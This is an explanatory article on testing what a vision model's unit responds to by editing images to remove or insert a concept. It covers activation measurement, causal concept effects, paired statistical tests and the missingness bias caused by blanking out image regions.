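# Testing what a vision model's unit responds to by removing or adding a concept in images

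## What a unit hypothesis claims and how an edited image tests it

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes something from it, such as a class label or a list of numbers that other software can compare. It has many layers, each with hundreds or thousands of units, which are small parts that compute numbers of their own. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, often describe a unit in a few words, such as "responds to bow ties" or "responds to volcanoes." People use these descriptions to audit models and to decide which parts of a model to keep, so it matters whether the descriptions are true. One test is to edit an image so that only the named concept is added or removed, run both versions through the model, and compare the unit's responses.

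### Units, activations and receptive fields

A *unit* is one neuron, channel or learned feature inside a vision model. Its *activation* is a single number that measures its response to an image. How that number is computed depends on the type of network.

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid with one value for every position of the filter. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, and for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels each channel is a 7 by 7 grid. Averaging the 49 values gives one number per channel. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels channel 1564 of such a network "volcano". It uses a language model to propose labels, generates images of each candidate concept, and keeps the label whose images produce the highest average activation. *A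 Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest value in the grid instead of the average.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes information between the lists at every layer through attention. At the end, one list summarises the whole image, and a neuron there is one entry in that list, so there is no grid to average. Zaigrajew and colleagues gave the label "hen" to neuron 64 of DINOv3, a transformer that learned from images without human labels. Older labelling methods gave "chicken". This small difference is testable. If "hen" is right, swapping the hen in a photograph for a rooster should lower the activation.

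The *receptive field* of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. For a convolutional network whose layers form a single chain, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width in pixels:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers, because one step in a deep layer corresponds to many pixels in the image. For example, the layer conv5_3 of VGG-16, an older classifier, comes at the end of five blocks of convolutions (width 3, stride 1), with a pooling layer (width 2, stride 2) after each of the first four. These blocks, with their pooling layers, add 5, 10, 28, 56 and 96 pixels, which with the initial 1 makes 196. On a 224-pixel image,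 a single value in the grid therefore already depends on most of the picture. For the last layer of ResNet-50, the longest path through the network gives more than 400 pixels, which is wider than the image. In a transformer, every patch can influence every other from the first attention layer on.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off in a Gaussian shape from the centre of the receptive field, so the effective field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one. Still, in the deeper layers, where nameable concepts are most common, a change almost anywhere in the picture can reach the unit. If an edit removes a bow tie and also lightens the wallpaper, both changes can therefore affect the activation.

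### From top images to a description

The usual way to describe a unit is to run a large image collection through the model and look at the images that activate the unit most. In MAIA, a system by Rott Shaham and colleagues, a vision-language model designs and runs its own experiments on units. It often begins with the 15 images that activate the unit most from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses up to five top samples and has a model complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...", instructing it to be specific and not to hedge.

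A *unit hypothesis* is a claim in words about which visual concept makes a unit respond. The claim is causal, but a list of the unit's top images can only show which concepts were present when its activation was high. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that, without further experiments, labels based on such images are "often unreliable as causal descriptions".

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes a unit whose top images showed people in formal attire and close-ups of their chins and necks. From these images, MAIA proposed that the unit might respond to facial expressions, chins, or neckties. All three explanations fit. Bow ties appear with collars and faces, and often in indoor light, so a unit that responded to any one of these would have much the same top fifteen images. *Multimodal Model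 Diffing* checks descriptions on held-out positive samples and random negatives, but this is of limited help because the held-out bow ties appear with collars and faces too.

Training data can make it hard to tell whether a unit responds to an object alone or to the object together with its background. Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of four dog breeds, pairs each breed with a particular kind of background in the training images and changes the pairings in the test images. MAIA's project page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), shows one unit in a classifier trained on this data that responds to a combination of breed and background, and another that responds to a breed whatever the background. The top training images could look alike for both. Rott Shaham and colleagues took 50 informative units and kept the 22 that MAIA's experiments had marked as independent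 of background. A classifier using only those 22 got 83.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.1% for the original model with all 512 units and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method.

Generating new images from a unit's description is a partial causal test. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. It derives a description from the images that excite a neuron most and those that suppress it most, generates new images from that description, and checks the predicted responses on a "digital twin", a computer model of the neurons. A correct prediction is evidence that the description contains information about the neuron. But an image generator given the prompt "bow tie" will usually add a collar and a face, because it learned from photographs in which they appear together. Editing an existing image can keep the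 collar and face fixed while adding or removing the bow tie.

### The test in four steps

The test starts with a hypothesis specific enough to be shown wrong. If a unit responds to bow ties, its activation should fall when a bow tie is removed from an image and rise when one is added, with everything else unchanged. Rival explanations should also be stated as predictions, because they imply different results for the same edits.

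| If the unit responds to | Bow tie replaced by plain shirt | Bow tie replaced by long necktie | Smile changed to frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| bow ties | falls | falls | no change |
| neckties of any kind | falls | no change | no change |
| chins | no change | no change | no change |
| facial expressions | no change | no change | changes |

Distinguishing a bow-tie unit from a necktie unit requires replacing the bow tie with a long necktie. The obvious experiment, replacing it with a plain shirt, doesn't distinguish them.

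The next step is to make an *edit pair*, an image and an edited version of it that are meant to differ only in the concept under test. The edit is either a removal, which takes the concept out, or an insertion, which puts it in. A removal needs a photograph to which the unit responds strongly, so that the response has room to fall. An insertion needs a photograph without the concept, such as a face above a bare neck. Images have no empty pixels, so a removal always puts something in the bow tie's place. A black rectangle over the collar is easy to make, but the model then responds to the rectangle, which is one source of the distortion that researchers call missingness bias.

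Newer tools put plausible content there instead. Most use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains, usually guided by a text prompt. Many diffusion models work in a compressed latent space, a much smaller array of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. To edit an image, they take it as a starting point or as an extra input.

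To record the activations, the researcher runs both images through the model at the same size and with the same preprocessing, then reads the same unit for each image, using either the average or the maximum of its activations for both.

The last step is to calculate the activation change, which is the activation on the edited image minus the activation on the original, so a fall is negative. If the bow-tie unit's activation is 9 on a portrait and 2 on the version with a plain shirt, the change is −7, a fall, as the hypothesis predicted. In the experiment that MIT CSAIL reports, MAIA instead added a bow tie to an image of a human face, and the unit's response rose. This is evidence against the unit responding to chins or facial expressions, provided the edit left the face unchanged. It does not rule out that the unit responds to neckties in general, or to any dark object at the collar.

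Zaigrajew and colleagues edited scene photographs to remove a concept. When they removed a volcano, the activation of unit 1564 dropped to near zero, and the same happened to unit 549 when they removed a steam train. But a single pair of original and edited images can mislead. One of the six removals they show for unit 489 increased the activation.

Researchers still start with a unit's top images and then test edits. *AnyBottle* (2026), a system for building classifiers out of nameable concepts, includes a labelling agent modelled on MAIA. The agent's instructions are to run small experiments, with one to three generated or edited images at a time, and to revise its hypotheses after seeing the results.

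### Tanaka's reduction method

Neuroscientists met the same problem much earlier, with living cells. In the early 1990s Keiji Tanaka's group in Japan recorded from single cells in the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region essential for recognising objects by sight. The group reported in *Coding visual images of objects in the inferotemporal cortex* that most cells in the front part of this region needed something more complex than simple bars and disks. What they needed differed from cell to cell, and no experimenter can show a cell every object.

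*Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes how Tanaka's group identified the features that drive a cell. They first showed the cell many three-dimensional models of animals and plants from different angles. They filmed the models that drove it, displayed the images on a monitor, and picked the one that produced the strongest response. Then they simplified that image step by step while monitoring the cell. They called the smallest combination of features that still produced the maximal response the cell's "critical feature". For one cell, they started with a water bottle and ended with a vertical ellipse with a projection pointing down from it. *Exploration of complex visual feature spaces for object perception* (Leeds, Pyles and Tarr, 2014) describes the method as a search for the minimal stimulus that drives a neuron as strongly as the complete object does.

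After the reduction, the group modified the critical feature to see which parts of it mattered, which is very close to using an edit pair. One cell responded best to a model of a pear. Its critical feature was a rounded body with a rounded head sticking out towards ten o'clock and a smooth, concave neck between them. Neither the body nor the head evoked any response by itself. A square head abolished the response, and cutting the body in half lowered it by 51%. A neck with sharp corners lowered it by 78%, and a straight neck by 85%. The width and length of the projection hardly mattered. "Responds to pears" would have fit the cell's responses to the objects shown, but it would have been wrong about which feature caused them.

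The reduction method had limits that carry over to vision models. The first survey could miss a very effective object, and Tanaka's group could try only the simplifications they thought of during the recording. Responses also often grew as the picture became simpler, possibly because the removed parts had been suppressing the cell. The method also differs from an edit pair, because Tanaka reduced an object to the least that still activated the cell, whereas an edit pair removes one concept and keeps the rest of the photograph.

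Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011), in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex*, simulated the reduction method on a small convolutional network. When they showed it a reduced version of an image, the units tuned to that image responded far less, but the other units did not. The network had learned only 12 images, all from the original monkey work, so this result is weak evidence about modern models.

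Brain researchers have also started using generative editing. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), a study of face-selective brain areas, represents images as combinations of learned prototypes, sets the face prototypes to zero and regenerates the image. The faces disappear, while other objects and the background stay largely intact. The study also runs the reverse experiment, strengthening a prototype, and as a control strengthens a randomly chosen one.

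### Where the test goes wrong

Tanaka's group drew their simplified images, so they knew what each one changed. Researchers who use a generative model to edit images can't be sure of this. When Zaigrajew and colleagues asked an editing model to remove the concept behind unit 168, the concept remained in some of the pictures. The model may also alter unrelated content or the image's resolution, and Zaigrajew's group found that a change in resolution alone can lower activations. Even when the edit is sound, the result can be over-interpreted. According to MIT CSAIL, MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from very little evidence.

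## Measuring the change in a unit's activation

For one edit pair, the measurement is a subtraction. Let x be the original image, x′ the edited one, and a(x) the activation of the unit under test. The activation change is

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and for n pairs the mean activation change is

Δ̄ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Some researchers subtract in the opposite order. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) takes a classifier's probability for a class on the original images and subtracts its probability after an image editor has removed a concept, so a drop in probability gives a positive number.

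Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) use the same subtraction for language models in *CEBaB*. They had people rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the food, changed and the rest stayed the same. They call the difference in a model's output between the two versions the empirical individual causal concept effect. Their theoretical definition instead averages the model's output over all the reviews the person might have written had the food been different. An edited image is also only one of many possible edits. Running an image editor twice with different random seeds produces two slightly different shirts where the bow tie was, and Δ differs between them. Averaging Δ over a few edits of the same photograph reduces this noise.

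### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that the mean change estimates:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f is a classifier's output, C is a concept that is present (1) or absent (0), and E is an average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone set the concept to be present, rather than selecting images where it already was. The definition also applies to a hidden unit if f is the unit's activation. The mean change in activation when the concept is inserted then estimates the causal concept effect, and the mean change when it is removed estimates the negative of that effect.

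Goyal and colleagues explain the difference with bicycles and cars. Suppose the two often appear together in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to ignore cars when it recognises bicycles. Its bicycle score will still be higher on photographs with cars, because those photographs contain bicycles more often, but editing the cars out will barely change the score.

They measured this gap on images of a single coloured bar, where the class was the bar's orientation. A program drew the bars, so they could recolour each one and measure the exact effect of colour. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red, the classifier ignored colour and the exact effect was 0.00, but the plain difference between the average outputs for the two colours was 0.21. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the exact effect was 0.58 and the plain difference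 was 1.00.

They also tested pairs made by a generative model. When the model generated both images of a pair from scratch, the estimate in the 99%-and-1% case was 0.59, almost exactly right. When it encoded an existing test image and regenerated it in the other colour, the estimate was 0.30. The results were similar for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, where the exact effect was 0.694 and the two methods gave 0.651 and 0.345 respectively. The second method, which resembles an edit pair, found only about half of the true effect. Image editors are far better now than in 2019, but an edit that leaves traces of the concept behind will still underestimate the effect.

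The mean change over a set of removals is also narrower than the causal concept effect, because it only measures the concept's effect in photographs that already contain it. If all of them are portraits, the result doesn't measure the effect of bow ties on gift boxes. Goyal and colleagues also note that their definition assumes someone can change one concept without changing any others, which is impossible when concepts exclude each other. The measured effect of a bow tie therefore depends on what replaces it.

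### Choices that alter the number

**Maximum or average.** *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that scores unit descriptions by generating images of the described concept, averages a channel's grid over all positions, while MAIA takes the maximum. Suppose a photograph shows two men in bow ties, and a 7 by 7 grid has a 10 over one tie, an 8 over the other and zeros elsewhere. If an edit removes the first tie, the maximum falls only from 10 to 8, but the average falls from 0.37 to 0.16. But the average is also more sensitive to side effects. If an edit lightens the wallpaper and lowers all 49 values by 0.1, the average falls by 0.1, as much as if the edit had removed a response of 4.9 at one position. The maximum falls only from 10 to 9.9.

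In a vision transformer, the experimenter also has to choose where to read the unit's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found that the vector summarising the whole image barely reacted when they changed a small area. They therefore read the unit in each image patch's vector, and took the lowest value because they were looking for concepts that suppress a unit.

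In many networks, a unit's activation can be read before or after a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If inserting a bow tie raises a unit from −3 to −0.5, the reading before the ReLU rises by 2.5 and the reading after it doesn't change. The reading before the ReLU shows that the unit responds to the concept, but later layers can't use that response because they receive only the value after the ReLU. When a concept is removed, the reading after the ReLU can't fall below zero. Hesse and colleagues point out that, after the ReLU, an image that suppresses a unit looks the same as an image unrelated to it. Tests for an encoded absence, where a concept's presence lowers the activation, should therefore use the reading before the ReLU.

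Raw activations aren't comparable between models, or even between units. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in a network's last layer and averaged the activations over all channels, which gave 2.98 for VGG19 and 0.18 for ResNet-50. A fall of 0.15 would be almost the whole response in ResNet-50 but very little in VGG19. The usual remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the unit's activations on a large set of ordinary images. Kopf and colleagues do this in their mean activation difference, which is the average activation on images of the concept minus the average on control images, divided by the standard deviation on the control images. They checked it on the output units of ResNet18, where the right concept is known because each unit stands for one class. Images of the right class scored 6.46 on average, and images of a random class scored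 −0.11. Scaling exaggerates modest changes in units that are almost always at zero, because their standard deviation is tiny.

A mean activation difference doesn't show how broad a unit's concept is, however it is scaled. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested this by randomly deleting half of the correct labels for a unit's concept and checking whether the score got worse. The mean activation difference got worse for only about 60% of units, compared with over 99% for the correlation between labels and activations. The mean difference often misses the deleted labels because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on the one image in 1,000 that shows its concept and 0 on the rest. With half the labels missing, the labelled images still average 1 and the unlabelled ones average 0.0005, so the difference falls only from 1 to 0.9995. Editing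 images has the same limitation, since removing dogs from photographs lowers the activations of a "dogs" unit and a "pets" unit about equally. Telling them apart requires removing cats as well.

**Absolute or percentage change.** Zaigrajew and colleagues report falls as percentages of the starting activation. This is reasonable for images that activate a unit strongly, but misleading when the starting activation is small, because a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and a fall from 8 to 4 are both 50%. The problem is well known in medical statistics, where *Analysis of data with dependent measures in clinical and experimental studies* notes that heavier patients lose more weight in an obesity treatment but a smaller percentage of their body weight. Percentages are useless for most insertions, which start near zero. Absolute changes also depend on the starting activation, because an activation of 4 has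 further to fall than an activation of 1, so it helps to report the starting activations alongside the changes.

### Why the top images fall under almost any edit

Most removal tests start from the images that activate the unit most. A portrait ranks in the top 15 for a bow-tie unit because it contains a bow tie, but also because its lighting, framing and fabric happen to raise the activation. Suppose the bow tie contributes 2 to the activation, and these incidental details contribute 0 in an average bow-tie photograph but 1 in the top 15. Replacing all the incidental details with average ones would lower the activation by 1 even if the bow tie stayed the same, and replacing 30% of them would lower it by about 0.3. The network gives the same output for the same image every time, so this drop comes entirely from how the researcher chose the images, not from noise.

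Hesse and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice matters. In VGG19, the average starting activation was 3.72 for each channel's top 50 images, 2.98 for the top 100 and 2.25 for the top 200. Pasting random patches into a corner of the top 100 images lowered their average from 2.98 to 2.68.

Conversely, if someone tests an insertion on the images that activate the unit least, almost any edit will raise the activation. Choosing images at random from those that lack the concept avoids this.

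Researchers therefore have to compare the fall in activation after a removal with the fall after a control edit, which the same tool makes on the same image while leaving the concept in place. They can also reduce the problem by drawing some of the test images at random from all those that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the test images should differ from those used to write the description, because a description written to fit 15 images will suit those 15. They also found that samples of half top images and half random ones favoured descriptions that were too general, because such samples contain too few images that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

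### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A researcher has five portraits with bow ties and makes two edited copies of each. The removal replaces the bow tie with a plain shirt, and the control edit changes something else and leaves the bow tie alone.

| Image | Original | After removal | After control edit | Fall, removal | Fall, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
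| 1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 3.32 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 2.04 |

The unit's activation falls by an average of 2.36 after the bow tie is removed and 0.32 after the control edit. The net effect of removing the bow tie is the difference, 2.04.

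Clinical trials use the same calculation. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* gives it as the mean change in the treated group minus the mean change in the control group. The two groups in a trial are different people, and *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* argues that the analysis must always adjust for each patient's starting measurement. Here, both edits start from the same photograph, so the original activation cancels out and the last column is the activation after the control edit minus the activation after the removal. The selection effect also cancels if both edits disturb the incidental details equally.

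Image 4 needs inspection because the unit's activation hardly changed, and it fell less after the removal than after the control edit. The editor may have left the bow tie in, which would be a fault in the edit. Or the edit may have worked, and the unit may be responding to something else in that portrait, such as the collar, which would be evidence against the hypothesis. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should decide which it is, because a researcher who has seen them may look harder for flaws in images that contradict the hypothesis. If the bow tie is still there, the researcher can leave the pair out, say so, and report the net effect with and without it. Without image 4, the net effect is about 2.6.

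Measuring the change as a percentage would have made the result much more sensitive to a single portrait. If the researcher added a sixth portrait whose activation rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after removal, the mean fall would drop from 2.36 to 1.93, but the average percentage fall would drop from 69% to 24%.

### Paired tests

A significance test asks how often a difference this large would appear by chance if the concept made no difference. Each image in the example has both a removal and a control edit, so the right test is a paired one, which works on the differences in the last column. The paired t-test divides their mean by its standard error:

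t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of images. Here d̄ = 2.04, s = 1.31 and n = 5, so t = 3.48 and the p-value is about 0.025. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is 0.4 to 3.7, which is very wide.

It's a mistake to test the two falls separately. The fall after removal, tested against zero, has a p-value of 0.019. The fall after the control edit has a p-value of 0.003, because it is small but very consistent. Judged by these p-values, the edit that left the bow tie in place had the more convincing effect. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* illustrates the same error with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. Each group has 30 patients, and both groups improve by the same amount on average. A test within one group detects the improvement about three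 times in four, so in more than a third of such trials one group will show a significant improvement and the other won't.

The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and one failed edit can break this assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids the problem by using only the sign of each difference and its rank by size. Zaigrajew and colleagues use it to compare their labelling method with others, pairing the scores by neuron. However, it needs more data. With five images, its two-sided p-value can't go below 0.0625, even if all the differences have the same sign, and in the example it is 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six images, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign.

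### How many images and units

Five images, as in the invented example, are too few to measure an effect precisely. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If the differences varied as much as they do in the example, estimating the net effect to within 0.5 either way would take about 30 images.

Testing more images makes the result for one unit more certain, but estimating how common such units are in the model requires testing more units. Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA on 100 units per model, drawn at random from a range of layers, and Zaigrajew and colleagues averaged their benchmark scores over 100 neurons in each setting. With 100 units and 10 images each, the sample size for a claim about the model is 100, because images tested on the same unit aren't independent evidence. The simplest approach is to compute one net effect per unit and run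 the statistical test on those.

Testing many units also produces false positives. If a researcher tests all 2,048 channels in the last layer of ResNet-50 at the 0.05 level, about 100 will show a statistically significant change even if the concept affects none of them, so the threshold has to be stricter.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Two units can have the same mean fall in activation even when the pattern across images differs. One might fall by about 2 on every image, while another falls by 4 on half the images and not at all on the rest, perhaps because it responds to bow ties only when there is a face above them. The first result supports the description "responds to bow ties", but the second suggests that the description is incomplete. A plot with one line per image, joining the activations for the original, the control edit and the removal, shows the difference.

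If there are too many images to plot, the share of images that respond is a useful second number. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports an activation rate, the proportion of images generated from a description that strongly activate the unit. The equivalent for edit pairs is the share of images whose activation fell more after the removal than after the control edit, which is four out of five in the example. Kopf and colleagues report a related score, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. One extreme image can't distort this score much, but it reaches its maximum of 1 once every concept image activates the unit more than every control image, whether the gap is 0.5 or 5. The size of the change therefore has to be reported with it.

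## Blanking out image regions and the bias it causes

The simplest way to remove a concept from an image is to cover it up. The researcher picks a region, such as the rectangle around a bow tie, and replaces its pixels with a *baseline fill*, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the region. This needs no generative model and leaves every pixel outside the region unchanged. But the network also responds to the fill, which can distort the measured change in the unit's activation. This distortion is called *missingness bias*.

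### Sliding a square across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and ran their network, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, on every version. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the activation, summed over all grid positions, of the layer-5 channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Plotting that activation against the position of the square maps where the channel's response comes from.

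In the first of three photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face with a square lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not a nearby ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". In the second, the channel responded most to text on a car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third, the channel responded to faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. The last layers combine many channels, so a fall in class probability is poor evidence about what any one channel responds to.

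Zeiler and Fergus also checked whether covering the same body part changes a hidden layer in the same way from picture to picture. They covered the left eye in five frontal photographs of dogs and compared which layer-5 features rose and which fell. They repeated this with the right eye, the nose and randomly chosen parts of the dog. The eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069, the nose 0.079 and the random parts 0.107, where lower means more consistent. The gap almost disappeared in layer 7. Five dogs are very few, but the random parts provide a baseline for judging the eye scores.

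Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used much smaller occluders to measure how large an area each unit responds to. They took the images that activated a unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, moving a random 11-by-11-pixel patch by 3 pixels between copies. The change in activation at each position formed a "discrepancy map". They centred each map on the unit's peak response and averaged the maps over the images. In the last pooling layer of a scene classifier, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide, while the measured one averaged 72 pixels. In the first pooling layer the two were nearly equal, at 19 and 17.8 pixels.

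An 11-pixel patch covers about 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image. It can show where a unit responds, but it is too small to remove a whole object such as a bow tie. To remove whole objects, Zhou and colleagues used a procedure inspired by Tanaka's reduction method. They deleted segments of an image one by one, each time choosing the segment whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, and stopped when the network misclassified the image. The simplified bedroom images still contained the bed in 87% of cases but the wall in only 28%. This experiment measured the class score rather than a unit's response.

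Larger occluders also disturb more of the network. *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2018) reports that a striped triangle placed over the object in a photograph affected more than 20% of a standard convolutional network's last feature map. It changed more than 45% of all activations beyond the first fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. When so many units react to a triangle, a change in one of them is weak evidence that the unit responds to what the triangle covered.

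### No fill is neutral

The choice of fill matters even for a unit that only computes a weighted sum of pixels:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Setting pixel i to zero changes the activation by −wᵢxᵢ, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by wᵢ/2 on average. Suppose pixel 1 is black (x₁ = 0) and has weight 3, and pixel 2 is white (x₂ = 1) and has weight 1. Setting each pixel to zero changes the activation by 0 for pixel 1 and by −1 for pixel 2, so pixel 2 looks more important. Adding noise changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so pixel 1 looks more important.

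*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. It then compares more than 15 attribution methods, which score how much each pixel matters to a prediction, by blanking out the pixels each method ranked highest. On a ResNet-50, which method performed best depended heavily on the fill used to replace those pixels.

Black is a popular fill because a pixel value of zero looks like "nothing", but zero can be meaningful. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where zero doesn't mean that the measurement is missing, because a real patient with that level would die. In images, many bow ties are black, so a black rectangle over one leaves a dark shape at the collar, and the activation may hardly fall even if the unit does respond to bow ties. *Towards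 Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports a similar problem with ResNet-50, which often classified the prairie grouse as a different bird, the black grouse, when black fill was used.

The usual alternative is a grey equal to the average colour of the training images. Many networks subtract that average from every pixel, so this grey reaches the first layer as zero. But a zero input doesn't produce zero activation, because most networks add constants and the rest of the picture isn't zero. Some objects, such as obelisks, are also grey.

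Random noise has no single colour that could match an object, but some units may respond to its texture, and some noisy pixels land close to the original values by chance. Averaging the unit's response over several draws of the noise corrects for the chance matches but not for the texture.

A blurred copy of the region looks more natural because it keeps the overall colours, but it can leave the concept in place. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed. Blurred blue sky still looks like blue sky, so this fill doesn't work for testing a unit that responds to sky.

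Any fill with a hard border also adds edges to the picture. Balasubramanian and Feizi blanked out a central square at every layer of a ResNet-50 and found high activations along the top edge of the square after the first residual block, an early group of layers. They suggest that the abrupt change from picture to zeros activates filters that respond to edges.

The outline of the fill can also reveal the object, since cutting out a pair of sunglasses exactly leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked photographs in two ways, with a mask that followed the labelled object's outline and with the same mask cut into four pieces and moved to opposite corners. Both masks cover the same amount of the image, but only the first has the object's shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, changing from the scattered mask to the object-shaped one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy much less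 with black or grey fill than with a method that hides the mask itself from the network, evidently because the network could still recognise the object from the shape of the hole. In a test of a bow-tie unit, a plain rectangle avoids this problem but also covers part of the collar.

A good fill would erase the information in the region while keeping the image similar to the training images. Picard and colleagues scored 11 fills on both criteria. They measured erasure by how much the classifier's raw outputs shrank as the fill spread over the image, and similarity by how far the network's internal representation of the image was from that of the nearest training image. No fill did well on both, and the better a fill erased information, the less the image resembled the training images. For most of the fills, the network still confidently predicted a class when the image contained nothing but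 the fill.

Picard and colleagues therefore propose computing a separate fill for each network by adjusting an image until the activations in the next-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. This gave a better compromise than the standard fills, and the resulting images looked very different between networks. The method only partly solves the problem for hidden units, because an image that produces almost no activation in the next-to-last layer may still activate a unit in a middle layer. Another option is to fill the region with plausible content from a generative model, but this has its own problems.

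### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues measured missingness bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. While much of the picture is visible, a good classifier should keep its answer or give a related one. When they removed squares from a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. With a random half of every image blacked out, many of its predictions fell into a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These mistakes are somewhat understandable, since scattered black squares look like a crossword.

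Varying the order in which squares are removed helps separate the effect of losing content from the effect of the fill. Jain and colleagues removed the squares at random, most salient first, or least salient first. The least salient squares are usually background, so losing them should matter little, but ResNet-50's predictions flipped rapidly even when those squares went first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture. They measured this by how close the old and new classes are in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy.

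The bias appeared in other convolutional networks, including a ResNet-18, an InceptionV3 and a VGG-16. It persisted when the fill was the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel instead of black, and when the removed regions were irregular instead of square. Blurring and very large squares reduced it. The result for large squares is mildly reassuring for tests of units, which usually cover one large region instead of dozens of small ones.

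One of their experiments comes close to removing a concept. They took 21,634 photographs with people in them from MS-COCO, a dataset with labelled objects. They removed the people and checked whether networks that list the objects in a picture still listed the same other objects. The lists changed more for a ResNet-50 with the people blacked out than for a transformer that received no data from those regions. Blacking out a person can therefore change whether a network lists a nearby chair.

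Missingness bias also affects tools that rely on blanking out, such as LIME, which explains a single prediction. LIME blanks out random sets of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the regions that remain. Each region's weight in this model is its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 random sets per image and eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or to the maximum. They then compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with two different colours agreed little more than random ones. They also blanked out the regions that LIME ranked highest, which should change predictions faster than blanking out random regions, but for ResNet-50 there was almost no difference between the two.

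### Removing regions without a fill

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill because its attention layers accept any number of tokens, the lists of numbers that represent image patches. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the removed patches before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens still encoded their patches' positions, and no colour or edge replaced the missing patches. With large parts of the image gone, a small transformer usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related class, and its predictions stayed spread over many classes. Blacking out patches biased the transformer less than it biased the ResNet, but more than deleting the tokens did.

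Token dropping works only for transformers, and only for someone who can change how the model runs. It is also coarse, because it removes whole patches. If a bow tie covers one corner of a patch, any collar or chin in that patch is dropped too.

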